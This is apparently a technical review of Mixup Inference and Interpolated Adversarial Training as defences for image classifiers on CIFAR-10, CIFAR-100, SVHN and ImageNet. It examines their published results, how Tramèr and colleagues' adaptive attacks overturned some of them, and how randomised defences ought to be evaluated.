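Mixup training alone gives a network almost no defence against repeated attacks. Mixup Inference, which Pang, Xu and Zhu proposed in 2019, also mixes each picture with clean ones when the network classifies it. On a CIFAR-10 network that already had some robustness, the method appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 42.5% to 63.4%. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the whole procedure, including the mixing, and accuracy fell to 43.9%.

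### How Mixup Inference classifies a picture

The defence needs a trained network F, a pool of clean pictures and a weight λ, which stays fixed instead of varying at random as it does in training. To classify a picture x, the program works as follows:

1. It chooses a class and draws a clean picture xₛ of that class from the pool.
2. It forms the mixture x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)xₛ.
3. It runs the network on the mixture and keeps the output.
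4. It repeats these steps N times, averages the outputs and predicts the class with the highest average.

In symbols,

F_MI(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ F(λx + (1 − λ)xₛ,ᵢ)

Pang and colleagues average class probabilities over 30 mixtures. Tramèr and colleagues describe a slightly different version that averages raw class scores over 15 mixtures, or five in one variant. Both versions run the network once per mixture for each prediction.

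Of the two main variants, MI-PL ("predicted label") draws the clean pictures from the class that the network predicts for x, while MI-OL ("other labels") draws them from all the other classes.

Their effects are easiest to see on an idealised network, trained perfectly with Mixup, that gives a clean picture's class a probability of 1 and is exactly linear between clean pictures. The table shows this network's average output with ten classes and λ = 0.5. In the attacked rows, the perturbation makes the network predict a wrong class for the unmixed picture but has no further effect once the picture is mixed.

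| Input | Variant | Probability of the true class | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | MI-PL | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | MI-OL | 0.5 | 0.056 for each |
| Attacked | MI-PL | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacked | MI-OL | 0.556 | 0 |

If a network were perfectly linear between pictures, MI-PL would leave its output on a clean picture unchanged, because every mixture combines two pictures of the same class. MI-OL would halve the probability of the true class and spread the other half over the nine remaining classes, so the prediction would stay correct but become much less confident. Real networks are not perfectly linear, so mixing may make them misclassify some clean pictures that they would normally classify correctly.

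On an attacked image, MI-PL draws its samples from the wrong class, which adds evidence for that class. Even in this favourable case, the true and wrong classes tie, but the probability of the predicted class drops from 1 to 0.5, which may reveal the attack. MI-OL avoids the wrong class and draws about one sample in nine from the true class, so it is better suited to recovering the right answer.

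Pang and colleagues' code also includes a combined version that uses MI-PL, with a threshold of 0.2, to flag inputs as adversarial and MI-OL to classify the flagged inputs.

### The argument that mixing weakens an attack

Let x = x₀ + δ, where x₀ is the clean picture and δ is the attacker's change. Pang and colleagues split the network's output into two parts:

F(x₀ + δ) = H(x₀) + G(δ; x₀)

H is the output on clean pictures, and G is the extra effect of the perturbation, which depends on both the perturbation and the picture it alters. They assume that Mixup training has made H linear between clean pictures. For a mixture, this gives

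F(x̃) = λH(x₀) + (1 − λ)H(xₛ) + G(λδ; x̃₀), with x̃₀ = λx₀ + (1 − λ)xₛ

The last term contains both mechanisms that they expect to help. Mixing shrinks the perturbation from δ to λδ, and it moves the perturbation from the image it was designed for to a mixture the attacker has not seen.

With λ = 0.5 and a budget of 8/255, the attack changes each pixel of the mixture by at most 4/255. In the earlier example, FGSM changed the cat picture from (200, 40) to (208, 32). Mixed equally with the dog picture (100, 240), the clean cat gives (150, 140) and the attacked cat gives (154, 136), so the change shrinks from (8, −8) to (4, −4). Mixing itself changes the picture much more than the attack does. An equal mixture of two random CIFAR-10 pictures is about 10 from each of them in ℓ2 distance, while the attacker's change is at most 1.74.

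Pang and colleagues count robustness as improved if, on an attacked picture, mixing raises the probability of the true class y and lowers that of the wrongly predicted class ŷ:

F_MI,y(x) > F_y(x) and F_MI,ŷ(x) < F_ŷ(x)

For MI-OL with K classes and the idealised network, their decomposition turns this into

λ + (1 − λ)/(K − 1) + E[G_y(λδ; x̃₀)] > 1 + G_y(δ; x₀)

E[G_ŷ(λδ; x̃₀)] < G_ŷ(δ; x₀)

where E is the average over the sampled pictures.

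Meeting this condition does not guarantee a correct prediction. Suppose an attack lowers the true class's probability from 1 to 0.1 and raises the wrong class's from 0 to 0.9. After mixing with λ = 0.5, the perturbation might still take 0.3 from the true class and add 0.6 to the wrong one. The true class then has a probability of 0.256 and the wrong class 0.6, so the picture is misclassified even though both inequalities hold.

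The condition also compares the effect of a single perturbation δ before and after mixing, whereas robust accuracy depends on the perturbation that is most harmful to the mixed system.

### A check with a linear score

In a talk about the paper, Pang and colleagues claimed that the two mechanisms "obtain higher signal-to-noise ratio". The calculation below, which is not theirs, checks that claim in the simple case of a linear classifier.

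Suppose a linear score f is positive for cats and negative for dogs. For any mixture,

f(λx + (1 − λ)xₛ) = λf(x₀) + λ(w·δ) + (1 − λ)f(xₛ)

where w contains the classifier's weights. Mixing multiplies the clean picture's score and the perturbation's effect by the same λ, so their ratio stays the same. All that remains is a shift, (1 − λ) times the average score of the sampled pictures. The shift depends on which pictures the defence samples, but not on whether anyone has altered the input.

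The table shows what the shift does when λ = 0.6 and the sampled cats and dogs have average scores of 1 and −1.

| Input | Score without mixing | Score with MI-PL | Score with MI-OL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Attacked cat | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Clean dog, hard to recognise | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

MI-OL corrects the label of the attacked cat, but it also mislabels the clean dog as a cat. The classifier gives both pictures a score of −0.5, so it cannot treat them differently. With MI-PL, the shift always has the same sign as the unmixed score, so it never changes a decision.

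An attacker who knows about MI-OL can exploit the shift. Lowering the cat's score from 1 to 0.6 leaves the unmixed prediction correct, so the defence mixes in dog images and obtains 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.04, a prediction of "dog". The attacker has to change the score by only 0.4, but would need a change of more than 1 without the defence.

The shift is weaker with more classes because the samples are spread over several of them. Even so, on the idealised ten-class network with λ = 0.5, MI-OL cuts the true class's lead on a clean picture from 1 to 0.444 but only halves the perturbation. For any λ below 1, it shrinks the lead more than the perturbation.

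Shrinking the perturbation therefore gives no advantage by itself. Any gain must come from the network's nonlinearity, which may make a perturbation fitted to x₀ less effective on a mixture. This can make the defence look strong against an oblivious attack, which fits its perturbation to the undefended network. An adaptive attacker can instead look for a perturbation that works across many mixtures.

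### Results from Pang and colleagues' tests

Pang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50. They trained some networks with Mixup at α = 1 and others with interpolated adversarial training, which applies Mixup to both clean and adversarial images. Their code uses a default attack budget of 8/255 and a ten-step PGD attack as its example. For MI-OL, they set λ to 0.5 for the Mixup networks and 0.6 for the adversarially trained ones.

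Most of the tests used oblivious attacks, in which PGD generated the adversarial images against the network without mixing. Pang and colleagues reported gains on both datasets. MI-OL raised the interpolated CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under untargeted attack from 42.5% to 63.4%.

They also compared Mixup Inference with adding Gaussian noise, rotating the picture, and random resizing or cropping at prediction time. These comparisons help show whether mixing disrupts a ready-made perturbation better than simpler random changes do, but not whether it would survive an attack designed for it. The simpler methods are also weak baselines. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) had already defeated a random cropping and rescaling defence with adaptive attacks.

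Pang and colleagues ran an adaptive test of MI-OL, using 1 to 30 samples to account for the random mixing. Accuracy on the interpolated CIFAR-10 network was still about 57%. On this evidence, the defence added more than 14 percentage points even against an attacker who knew about it.

### What was wrong with the adaptive test

Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because this adaptive attack lowered accuracy by only about six points more than the oblivious one. An attack designed for the defence should normally do much better than one that ignores it.

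The paper describes the adaptive attack in two different ways. The main text describes averaging several finished adversarial examples, each from a separate PGD run on the same original image. The appendix describes a single PGD run that averages the gradient over several mixtures at each step. The source code uses the first method.

A one-pixel example shows the difference between averaging perturbations and averaging gradients. Suppose the defence chooses between two mixtures at random, and raising the pixel by one unit increases the loss by 3 on the first mixture and decreases it by 1 on the second. Separate PGD runs with a budget of 8 would move the pixel to +8 for the first mixture and −8 for the second. These average to 0, so the combined attack leaves the pixel unchanged. If the attacker averages the gradients instead, the result is positive, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the pixel moves to +8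 and the average loss rises by 8.

Averaging finished attacks can therefore waste much of the perturbation budget. If 30 runs each moved a pixel by 8, up or down at random, their average would typically be only about 1.5 from the original value. In practice the runs would agree on some pixels, so less of the budget would be wasted, but each run would still have been fitted to something other than the average output that determines the prediction.

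### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues treated the mixing as part of the network in their attack. At each step, the attacker mixed the current picture with a fresh random set of clean pictures, ran the mixtures through the network, averaged the outputs as the defence does and computed the gradient of the loss on that average. The attack took 50 steps of size 1/255 within the budget of 8/255 and used as many mixtures per step as the defence used for a prediction.

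They tested only MI-OL, as Pang and colleagues recommended, and only on the interpolated CIFAR-10 network, the strongest base model in the paper.

| Defence | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated network alone | Untargeted attack | 42.5% |
| Interpolated network with MI-OL | Oblivious | 63.4% |
| Interpolated network with MI-OL | Pang and colleagues' adaptive attack | About 57% |
| Interpolated network with MI-OL | Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack | 43.9% |

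Only 1.4 points of the apparent 20.9-point gain remained, and even that may not be real. The figures with and without mixing come from different attacks, and if the test used 1,000 pictures, as Pang and colleagues' scripts for the comparison methods do, the standard error is about 1.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues expected more steps or repeated runs to lower accuracy further, but they stopped because the attack needed so much computation. With 15 mixtures, 50 steps require 750 forward and backward passes for each picture.

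They noted that they had not needed expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over a defence's random choices. Mixup Inference already averages over several mixtures to make its predictions reliable, so each gradient through the full defence is also an average, which makes it more stable for the attacker to use.

The re-evaluation leaves out the original paper's results for CIFAR-100, MI-PL, the combined version and networks trained with plain Mixup. The defence is unlikely to do much better in these cases. MI-PL lets the attacker influence which class the defence samples from, since a successful attack on the unmixed image changes the predicted label. A plain Mixup network has almost no robustness to repeated attacks, so any robustness would have to come from the mixing at prediction time. Still, only a test of the full defence could show how much accuracy remains.

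Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all thirteen defences before publishing. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. The paper does not name the group that did not reply, but Pang and colleagues had advised on which variant to test, so they were probably among those who agreed. The public code does not reflect the new result, and its instructions still present only the original adaptive attack. The code was last changed in July 2020, five months after the re-evaluation appeared, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

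Tramèr and colleagues claimed that a defence needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can call it robust, but they did not conclude that the ideas behind the defences were worthless. In the best available test, Mixup Inference shows no clear benefit over the same network without mixing, and each prediction takes many times the computation.

### How randomness can look like robustness

Mixup Inference is one of many defences that randomly change the input before classifying it. This randomness makes the gradients vary, which can weaken an attack. It also makes the attack's success harder to measure, since the same adversarial image may fool the network on one run and fail on the next.

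ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, deletes a large share of the pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the original attack, which did not average over the deletions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35% for a network with standard training and 50% for an adversarially trained one. When they averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives the same architecture more than 40%, so ME-Net appears to have made the adversarially trained network weaker. They suggested that the attack used during training had been too weak to find the most harmful examples.

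*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found that a random defence's measured effectiveness is highly correlated with how much its input gradient varies. We would expect this if randomness mainly disrupts the attack, but the correlation does not prove it, because a defence could both vary its gradient and remove adversarial examples.

A more direct test is to remove the randomness and see whether the defence stays robust. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) converted several randomised defences into deterministic versions without losing robustness. In every defence it examined, the robustness came from another effect that a deterministic system could reproduce. The same test for Mixup Inference would be to choose the clean pictures once and reuse them for every prediction. If accuracy under a strong attack stayed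 the same, the random choice of pictures would not have contributed to the robustness.

Random predictions can even help an attacker who can retry. Suppose the defence misclassifies an adversarial image on 10% of runs. An attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A test that submits each image once would miss most of this risk.

The 2018 work on randomised defences compared three of them, including its own Randomized Squeezing, which combines random changes with a method that removes fine detail from the input. Adaptive attacks defeated all three, but more randomness made high-confidence adversarial examples harder to produce. This may help in practice when the attacker has limited computing time or queries, but it does not raise true robust accuracy.

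*RobustBench* acknowledges that some defences also use randomness to derive robustness certificates, which are proofs that no change within a certain size can alter the prediction. Pang and colleagues' condition for improved robustness describes when mixing weakens a given perturbation. It is not a certificate, because it does not rule out that another perturbation would succeed.

### Testing a random defence

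Attackers usually handle a defence's randomness by averaging gradients over it, but this attack can be too weak to reveal that a defence has very little robustness. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied defences that apply random image transformations, including BaRT, which had reported impressive results on ImageNet. They found that the attack used in BaRT's own evaluation was ineffective. They then built their own random-transformation defence and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The commonly used averaged-gradient attack reduced its accuracy by 19%, and their stronger attack reduced it by 83%.

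When Sitawarin and colleagues used the stronger attack to generate examples for adversarial training, the defence became much more robust. This is consistent with ME-Net, whose combination with adversarial training seems to have suffered from a weak training attack.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that, before any averaging, the evaluator fix one random choice and attack the resulting deterministic classifier. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the evaluator gradually restores the randomness and watches how the success rate changes. For Mixup Inference, this would mean starting with a single fixed clean image and then adding more images.

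Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more demanding test of the attack itself. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. The procedure for each test picture is as follows:

1. The evaluator samples altered copies of the picture, some well inside the ε-ball and others on its surface.
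2. All layers of the network except the last stay as they are. The evaluator trains a new last layer to put the inner copies in one class and the surface copies in another.
3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every surface copy is an adversarial example within the budget. If it does not, the evaluator skips the picture.
4. The evaluator runs the original attack on the modified network. For comparison, a random search tries about as many points as the attack does, which shows how hard the task is.

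An attack that often fails on the modified network is too weak to support a claim about the original network. Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defences they had selected, and the original attacks failed it for eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. The attacks that broke the defences passed the test.

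The test would need some adjustment for Mixup Inference. The evaluator would have to build the new last layer with the mixing step in place, so that the surface copies remain adversarial after mixing. Zimmermann and colleagues expect defences with unusual designs to need their own versions of the test. Their test for defences that include a detector is relevant to the combined version of Mixup Inference, which uses MI-PL to flag attacks. In that test, the attack must find examples that escape the detector and, in a separate run, examples that trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the first task by accident but is unlikely to pass both.

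*RobustBench* avoids the problem by excluding randomised classifiers from its leaderboard, and cites Mixup Inference as an example. One reason is that averaging gradients is not always enough. Another is that a randomised classifier may give different answers for the same picture, so the usual definition of robust accuracy no longer applies. The organisers said they would lift the restriction if a reliable standard test became available. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) still listed attacks that average over randomness as an open problem for defences that alter the input, along with the extra computation these defences need and their lower accuracy on clean pictures.

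## Interpolated Adversarial Training

Neither Mixup training nor Mixup Inference adds much protection against a repeated attack aimed at the whole system. Interpolated Adversarial Training (IAT; Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) relies on adversarial training for robustness and adds Mixup to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised a network's clean error from 4.43% to 12.32%, while IAT raised it only to 6.45%. The two had about the same accuracy under 20-step PGD. A later comparison by another group found a smaller gain in clean accuracy over adversarial training alone, and a loss of 3.4 points under AutoAttack.

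### How one training step works

Each update of the weights uses the same pictures twice, once clean and once attacked:

1. The program draws a batch of pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ.
2. It blends random pairs of clean pictures and their labels, as in ordinary Mixup, and computes the loss L_c on the blends.
3. It goes back to the unblended pictures and runs PGD on each one against the current network, using the picture's original label. The result is an attacked picture x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + δ̂ᵢ.
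4. It blends random pairs of attacked pictures and their labels, and computes the loss L_a on these blends.
5. It averages the two losses and updates the weights once.

In symbols,

L = (L_c + L_a) / 2

L_c = average of ℓ(f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ), λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ)

L_a = average of ℓ(f(λx̂ᵢ + (1 − λ)x̂ⱼ), λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ)

PGD runs before the blending, so it looks for changes that harm each picture separately. In the earlier two-pixel example, an attack changed the cat from (200, 40) to (208, 32). If an attack also changes the dog from (100, 240) to (92, 232), then with λ = 0.7 the attacked blend is (173.2, 92), while the clean blend is (170, 100). The second pixel moves by 8 because both attacks lowered it by 8. The first pixel moves by only 3.2 because the attacks changed it in opposite directions and partly cancel.

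A second variant of IAT uses Manifold Mixup, which blends either the input images or the hidden representations after the first or second block of layers. Lamb and colleagues set α to 1 for Mixup and 2 for Manifold Mixup.

With seven PGD steps, one update takes about nine forward and backward passes, seven for the attack and one for each loss. Training on attacked pictures alone takes eight, so IAT needs roughly an eighth more computation. Blending adds almost no computation. Lamb and colleagues contrast this with an automated search for robust network designs, which reached 6.8% clean error and about 50% accuracy under seven-step PGD but required training 9,360 candidate networks.

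### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Lamb and colleagues tested PreActResNet18 and a much wider residual network, whose depth the paper gives as 20 layers in one place and 28 in another. They trained every network for 200 epochs. Training attacks took seven steps of size 2 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8, and test attacks used the same budget. The table gives clean error, followed by accuracy under each attack.

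| Dataset and network | Training | Clean error | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide | Standard | 4.43% | 43.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial | 12.32% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 45.1% |
| | IAT, Mixup | 6.45% | 66.2% | 50.1% | 45.1% |
| | IAT, Manifold Mixup | 6.48% | 64.8% | 49.9% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | Standard | 5.88% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial | 14.12% | 51.4% | 42.2% | 39.0% |
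| | IAT, Mixup | 10.12% | 59.3% | 44.6% | 38.4% |
| | IAT, Manifold Mixup | 10.30% | 57.5% | 44.2% | 38.2% |
| SVHN, wide | Standard | 3.07% | 60.6% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| | Adversarial | 6.14% | 70.9% | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| | IAT, Mixup | 3.47% | 77.9% | 54.3% | 41.6% |
| | IAT, Manifold Mixup | 3.38% | 77.7% | 57.4% | 47.2% |
| SVHN, 18 layers | Standard | 3.47% | 49.3% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| | Adversarial | 5.27% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 45.6% |
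| | IAT, Mixup | 3.63% | 76.4% | 52.3% | 45.4% |
| | IAT, Manifold Mixup | 3.61% | 75.1% | 53.4% | 45.9% |

The main claim about clean error holds for the wide CIFAR-10 network, where IAT with Mixup removed about three quarters of the error that adversarial training had added. It removed about half on the 18-layer network and nearly all on SVHN.

The claim that robustness stays the same depends on the number of attack steps. Under seven-step PGD, IAT beat adversarial training in seven of the eight comparisons. Under 20-step PGD, it beat it in only two, both with Manifold Mixup on SVHN. Most of the 20-step differences are under one point, which is within the variation between training runs, but IAT with Mixup scored 4.9 points below adversarial training on the wide SVHN network.

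FGSM again overstates robustness. Under FGSM, IAT with Mixup is three to eight points ahead of adversarial training on all four combinations, but it has no lead on any of them under 20-step PGD.

The same experiments also measured PGD accuracy for networks trained with mixing alone, which Verma and colleagues had not reported. Under 20 steps, Mixup kept at most 1.2% accuracy and Manifold Mixup at most 6.0%, so IAT's robustness comes from its adversarial examples. On SVHN, the 18-layer Manifold Mixup network still had 27.5% accuracy after seven steps, so a seven-step test would have made it look partly robust.

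### More steps, other budgets and transferred attacks

Lamb and colleagues also tested the 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks against stronger attacks, increasing the number of PGD steps from 5 to 1,000 at a budget of 5. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.2% for adversarial training, from 58.7% to 54.4% for IAT with Mixup and from 59.3% to 56.4% for IAT with Manifold Mixup. Nearly all of the drop had occurred by 20 steps. IAT with Mixup was more accurate than adversarial training at 5 steps but less accurate at 1,000.

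They also varied the budget, with 20 PGD steps each time. The accuracies are as follows.

| Budget ε | Adversarial training | IAT, Mixup | IAT, Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 85.9% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| 1 | 78.6% | 82.1% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 71.5% | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| 5 | 56.3% | 55.0% | 56.8% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 21.5% | 23.0% |
| 15 | 7.6% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

Lamb and colleagues describe IAT as slightly better than adversarial training at small budgets and slightly worse at large ones. IAT leads at small budgets because its clean accuracy is four points higher, but it loses somewhat more accuracy to an attack of a given size. At ε = 2, adversarial training loses about 14 points and IAT with Mixup about 15. At ε = 8, they lose 47 and 51 points. IAT is still the better choice for someone who expects mostly clean pictures and very small attacks.

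To check for gradient masking, the paper computed adversarial examples on each of the three networks and tested them on the other two, at ε = 2, 5 and 10. Attacks using a network's own gradients were the strongest in every case. At ε = 10, they reduced the accuracy of IAT with Mixup to 21.5%, while examples from the other two networks reduced it to 51.3% and 48.7%. At ε = 50, the accuracy of all three networks fell to zero.

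These results make severe gradient masking unlikely. However, all three source networks had been adversarially trained, and Lamb and colleagues describe a PGD attack that starts from the clean image. They don't report using random restarts, a margin loss or a gradient-free attack, all of which had exposed weaknesses in logit squeezing or label smoothing.

### What lowers the clean error

IAT differs from Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training in two ways: it blends pictures, and it devotes half of the loss to clean ones. The second change can raise clean accuracy without any blending. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generalist*, place the possible weightings on one scale, which amounts to

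L = (1 − β) L_clean + β L_adv

Setting β = 1 gives Mądry and colleagues' method, β = 0 gives standard training, and β = 1/2 gives the "half-half" loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014.

The weighting can have a very large effect. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16 and tested it with 2,000 steps of targeted PGD, which tries to make the network predict a particular wrong class. Training with equal weights on clean and attacked pictures gave 78.0% clean accuracy and 20.9% robust accuracy, while training on attacked pictures alone gave 62.3% and 39.2%. The networks trained on both kept losing accuracy as the number of attack steps grew, so a short attack would have hidden much of the difference.

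The effect was much smaller in earlier ImageNet experiments with one-step attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) used batches of 32 images and found that making more than 16 of them adversarial did not significantly improve robustness and lowered clean accuracy by up to another percentage point.

IAT trains on both clean and attacked pictures, so comparing it with purely adversarial training would confuse the effect of blending with the effect of clean data. Lamb and colleagues state that their adversarial-training baseline also used both kinds of picture, so the fall in clean error from 12.32% with the baseline to 6.45% with IAT should be due to the blending.

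The baseline in "Interpolated Adversarial Training" had 12.32% clean error and 45.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, almost the same as the 12.7% and 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained only on adversarial examples. This is puzzling because half of the baseline's loss came from clean examples, which should normally lower the clean error by more than that. The two networks differ slightly in depth, so the match may be a coincidence. A purely adversarial baseline trained with the same code would have settled the question.

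Xie and Yuille attribute the robustness lost by adding clean pictures to adversarial training to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs by their average and spread over the batch. Clean and attacked pictures have quite different averages and spreads, so one set of statistics fits neither group well. When they gave each group its own normalisation layers, the network trained on both reached 38.3% robust accuracy with the layers for attacked pictures, only 0.9 points below purely adversarial training. With the layers for clean pictures, its clean accuracy was about the same as that of standard training. At test time, however, nobody knows whether a given picture has been attacked, and so which layers it needs. IAT also trains one network on both kinds of picture, so it may lose robustness in a similar way, but Lamb and colleagues do not discuss normalisation.

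The experiments do not separate the effect of blending the clean batch from that of blending the attacked batch, because the baseline blends neither and IAT blends both. Training one network with only the clean batch blended and another with only the attacked batch blended would show which matters. Mixup reduced the wide CIFAR-10 network's clean error more in adversarial training than in standard training, by 5.9 points compared with 1.2. This may be partly because adversarially trained networks overfit more, which leaves more for a regulariser to correct.

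Lamb and colleagues offer two explanations of their own. One is that adversarial training needs more data than standard training, and blending creates new training examples. The other is that adversarial training makes a network's hidden features keep too much detail about each picture, which would harm its accuracy on new ones. To test the second explanation, they froze the features of trained networks and trained a small two-layer network on top to reproduce random labels for 10,000 examples. A network can reproduce random labels only by memorising them, so a high score means that the features preserve a lot of detail.

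| Training of the features | Accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% |
| Adversarial | 97.0% |
| Manifold Mixup | 64.2% |
| IAT, Manifold Mixup | 71.0% |

IAT's features clearly retain less detail than those of adversarial training. But features from standard training scored 21 points higher than IAT's, and standard training had lower clean error than IAT on every dataset and network in the main results. Compression in this sense therefore can't be the whole explanation.

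### The theory in the extended version

An extended version of the paper applies the upper-bound argument for plain Mixup to L_a, with attacked pictures in place of clean ones. Its Theorem 1 states that

L_a ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ′‖₂ ≤ εᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ̂ᵢ + δ′), yᵢ) + error terms

The radius εᵢ has the same formula as for plain Mixup, but uses the attacked picture instead of the clean one. Minimising L_a therefore approximately limits the loss against an attacker who first makes the usual change δ̂ᵢ and then a further small change δ′.

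The assumptions are the same as in the plain Mixup theorem, but they apply to the attacked pictures. Among other things, the network must classify every attacked training picture correctly. Lamb and colleagues argue that training error reaches zero in many practical cases, but zero error is much harder to reach under attack than on clean data, and they do not report whether their CIFAR-10 networks reached it. As before, the approximation is reliable only for short moves. The paper illustrates it with α = 0.5, but the Mixup experiments used α = 1, which gives longer moves.

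The size of the extra change again depends on the margin. At α = 1, it is at most a third of the linearised distance from the attacked picture to the decision boundary. PGD has already pushed that picture towards the boundary, so the extra protection is smallest for the most vulnerable pictures.

Lamb and colleagues conclude that IAT preserves the effect of adversarial training and can add to it. As with plain Mixup, the theorem supports a weaker claim, because it does not show that IAT reaches a lower adversarial loss than ordinary adversarial training. IAT minimises the average of L_a and L_c. Since neither loss can be negative, L_a is at most twice that average, which also weakens the guarantee by a factor of two.

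If the additional change mattered in practice, IAT should have an advantage at budgets slightly above the one used in training. With training at ε = 8 and testing at ε = 10, both versions of IAT did worse than adversarial training. This result doesn't support the idea of extra robustness, though it is consistent with the theorem, which concerns training loss and an ℓ2 radius that may be tiny.

Theorem 2 concerns clean accuracy. It bounds the gap between the expected loss on new clean pictures and the IAT training loss:

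E[ℓ] − L ≤ 2𝓡 + 2τ√(ln(1/p)/2n) − Q/2 − G − error term

The complexity 𝓡 measures how well the networks considered could fit random noise. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − p, and τ limits how much the loss can vary. Q is the average amount by which attacks raise the training loss, and G is the average of the three Mixup penalty terms over the clean and attacked images. For training without Mixup on either batch, Theorem 3 gives the same bound without G and its error term. Lamb and colleagues infer that Mixup improves the bound whenever the sum of G and its error term is positive.

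It does not follow that blending also lowers the test loss. By the paper's Lemma 1, blending raises the training loss L by the same penalties that the bound subtracts. Adding L to both sides turns the bound into one on the test loss, and the penalties cancel, apart from the difference between one training set and an average over many. The gap shrinks because the training loss is higher.

Any real advantage must then come from a smaller 𝓡. Theorem 4 makes this plausible, because it rewrites L_a as the ordinary adversarial loss plus penalties on the gradient of the score at the attacked pictures, and that gradient depends on the network's weights. Lamb and colleagues tested this with a six-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Adversarial training enlarged the weights in every layer, and IAT prevented or reduced the increase. This supports the idea that IAT learns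 simpler networks, but the network tested was small and lacked the convolutional layers used in the main experiments. The bound covers clean test loss, so it does not guarantee robust accuracy on new pictures.

### Tests by other groups

Several groups have trained their own IAT networks and attacked them more strongly. The most useful comparison is in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which tested IAT and adversarial training on the same architecture with AutoAttack. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) used IAT as a baseline for a method that trains separate networks on clean and attacked pictures and periodically averages their weights. Pang and colleagues, who used IAT as the base for Mixup Inference, ran PGD for up to 200 steps on 1,000 test pictures. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10.

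| Source | Network | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 84.15% | 49.85% (20 steps) | 44.71% |
| Lau and colleagues | ResNet-18 | IAT | 86.45% | 47.88% (20 steps) | 41.27% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | IAT | 83.70% | 40.83% (20 steps) | 35.13% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | IAT | 88.04% | 48.85% (20 steps) | 42.23% |
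| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | IAT | 89.7% | 42.5% (200 steps) | – |

IAT does make a network more robust, since a network with standard training has zero accuracy under AutoAttack. But in Lau and colleagues' comparison, IAT gained 2.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.0 points under PGD and 3.4 under AutoAttack, whereas the original results suggested a gain in clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. In the same test, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures, gained robustness but lost clean accuracy, with 82.86% clean accuracy and 48.87% under AutoAttack.

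Lau and colleagues describe adversarial training as using only attacked images. If their baseline followed that description, part of IAT's gain in clean accuracy and part of its drop in robust accuracy may come from the clean half of its training loss. Wang and colleagues treat that half as central, describing IAT as adding a natural training loss to adversarial training without mentioning blending.

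The absolute figures vary a good deal between research groups. With ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack about six points lower than Lau and colleagues did, so differences in training shift the figures by more than the gap between IAT and its baseline. Only comparisons within one group's experiments can show what IAT adds.

On CIFAR-100, Pang and colleagues measured 64.7% clean accuracy for IAT, 26.6% under ten-step PGD and 24.0% under 200-step PGD. A network trained with Mixup alone had 74.2% clean accuracy and 5.2% under 200-step PGD. IAT's greater robustness therefore came with a 9.5-point drop in clean accuracy.

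Lau and colleagues also compared the two methods on larger pictures, using a version of ImageNet redrawn by a generative model. IAT had 76.75% clean accuracy, compared with 73.31% for adversarial training. IAT was slightly more accurate under FGSM (48.33% vs. 48.02%) but less accurate under 50-step PGD (37.58% vs. 38.88%). It did better under types of attack that were not used in training, such as fog chosen to cause errors (27.07% vs. 19.76%) and, on CIFAR-10, elastic distortions, which stretch parts of the picture (59.09% vs. 45.16%). Blending may therefore help against unfamiliar attacks even where it weakens the defence against the attack used in training.

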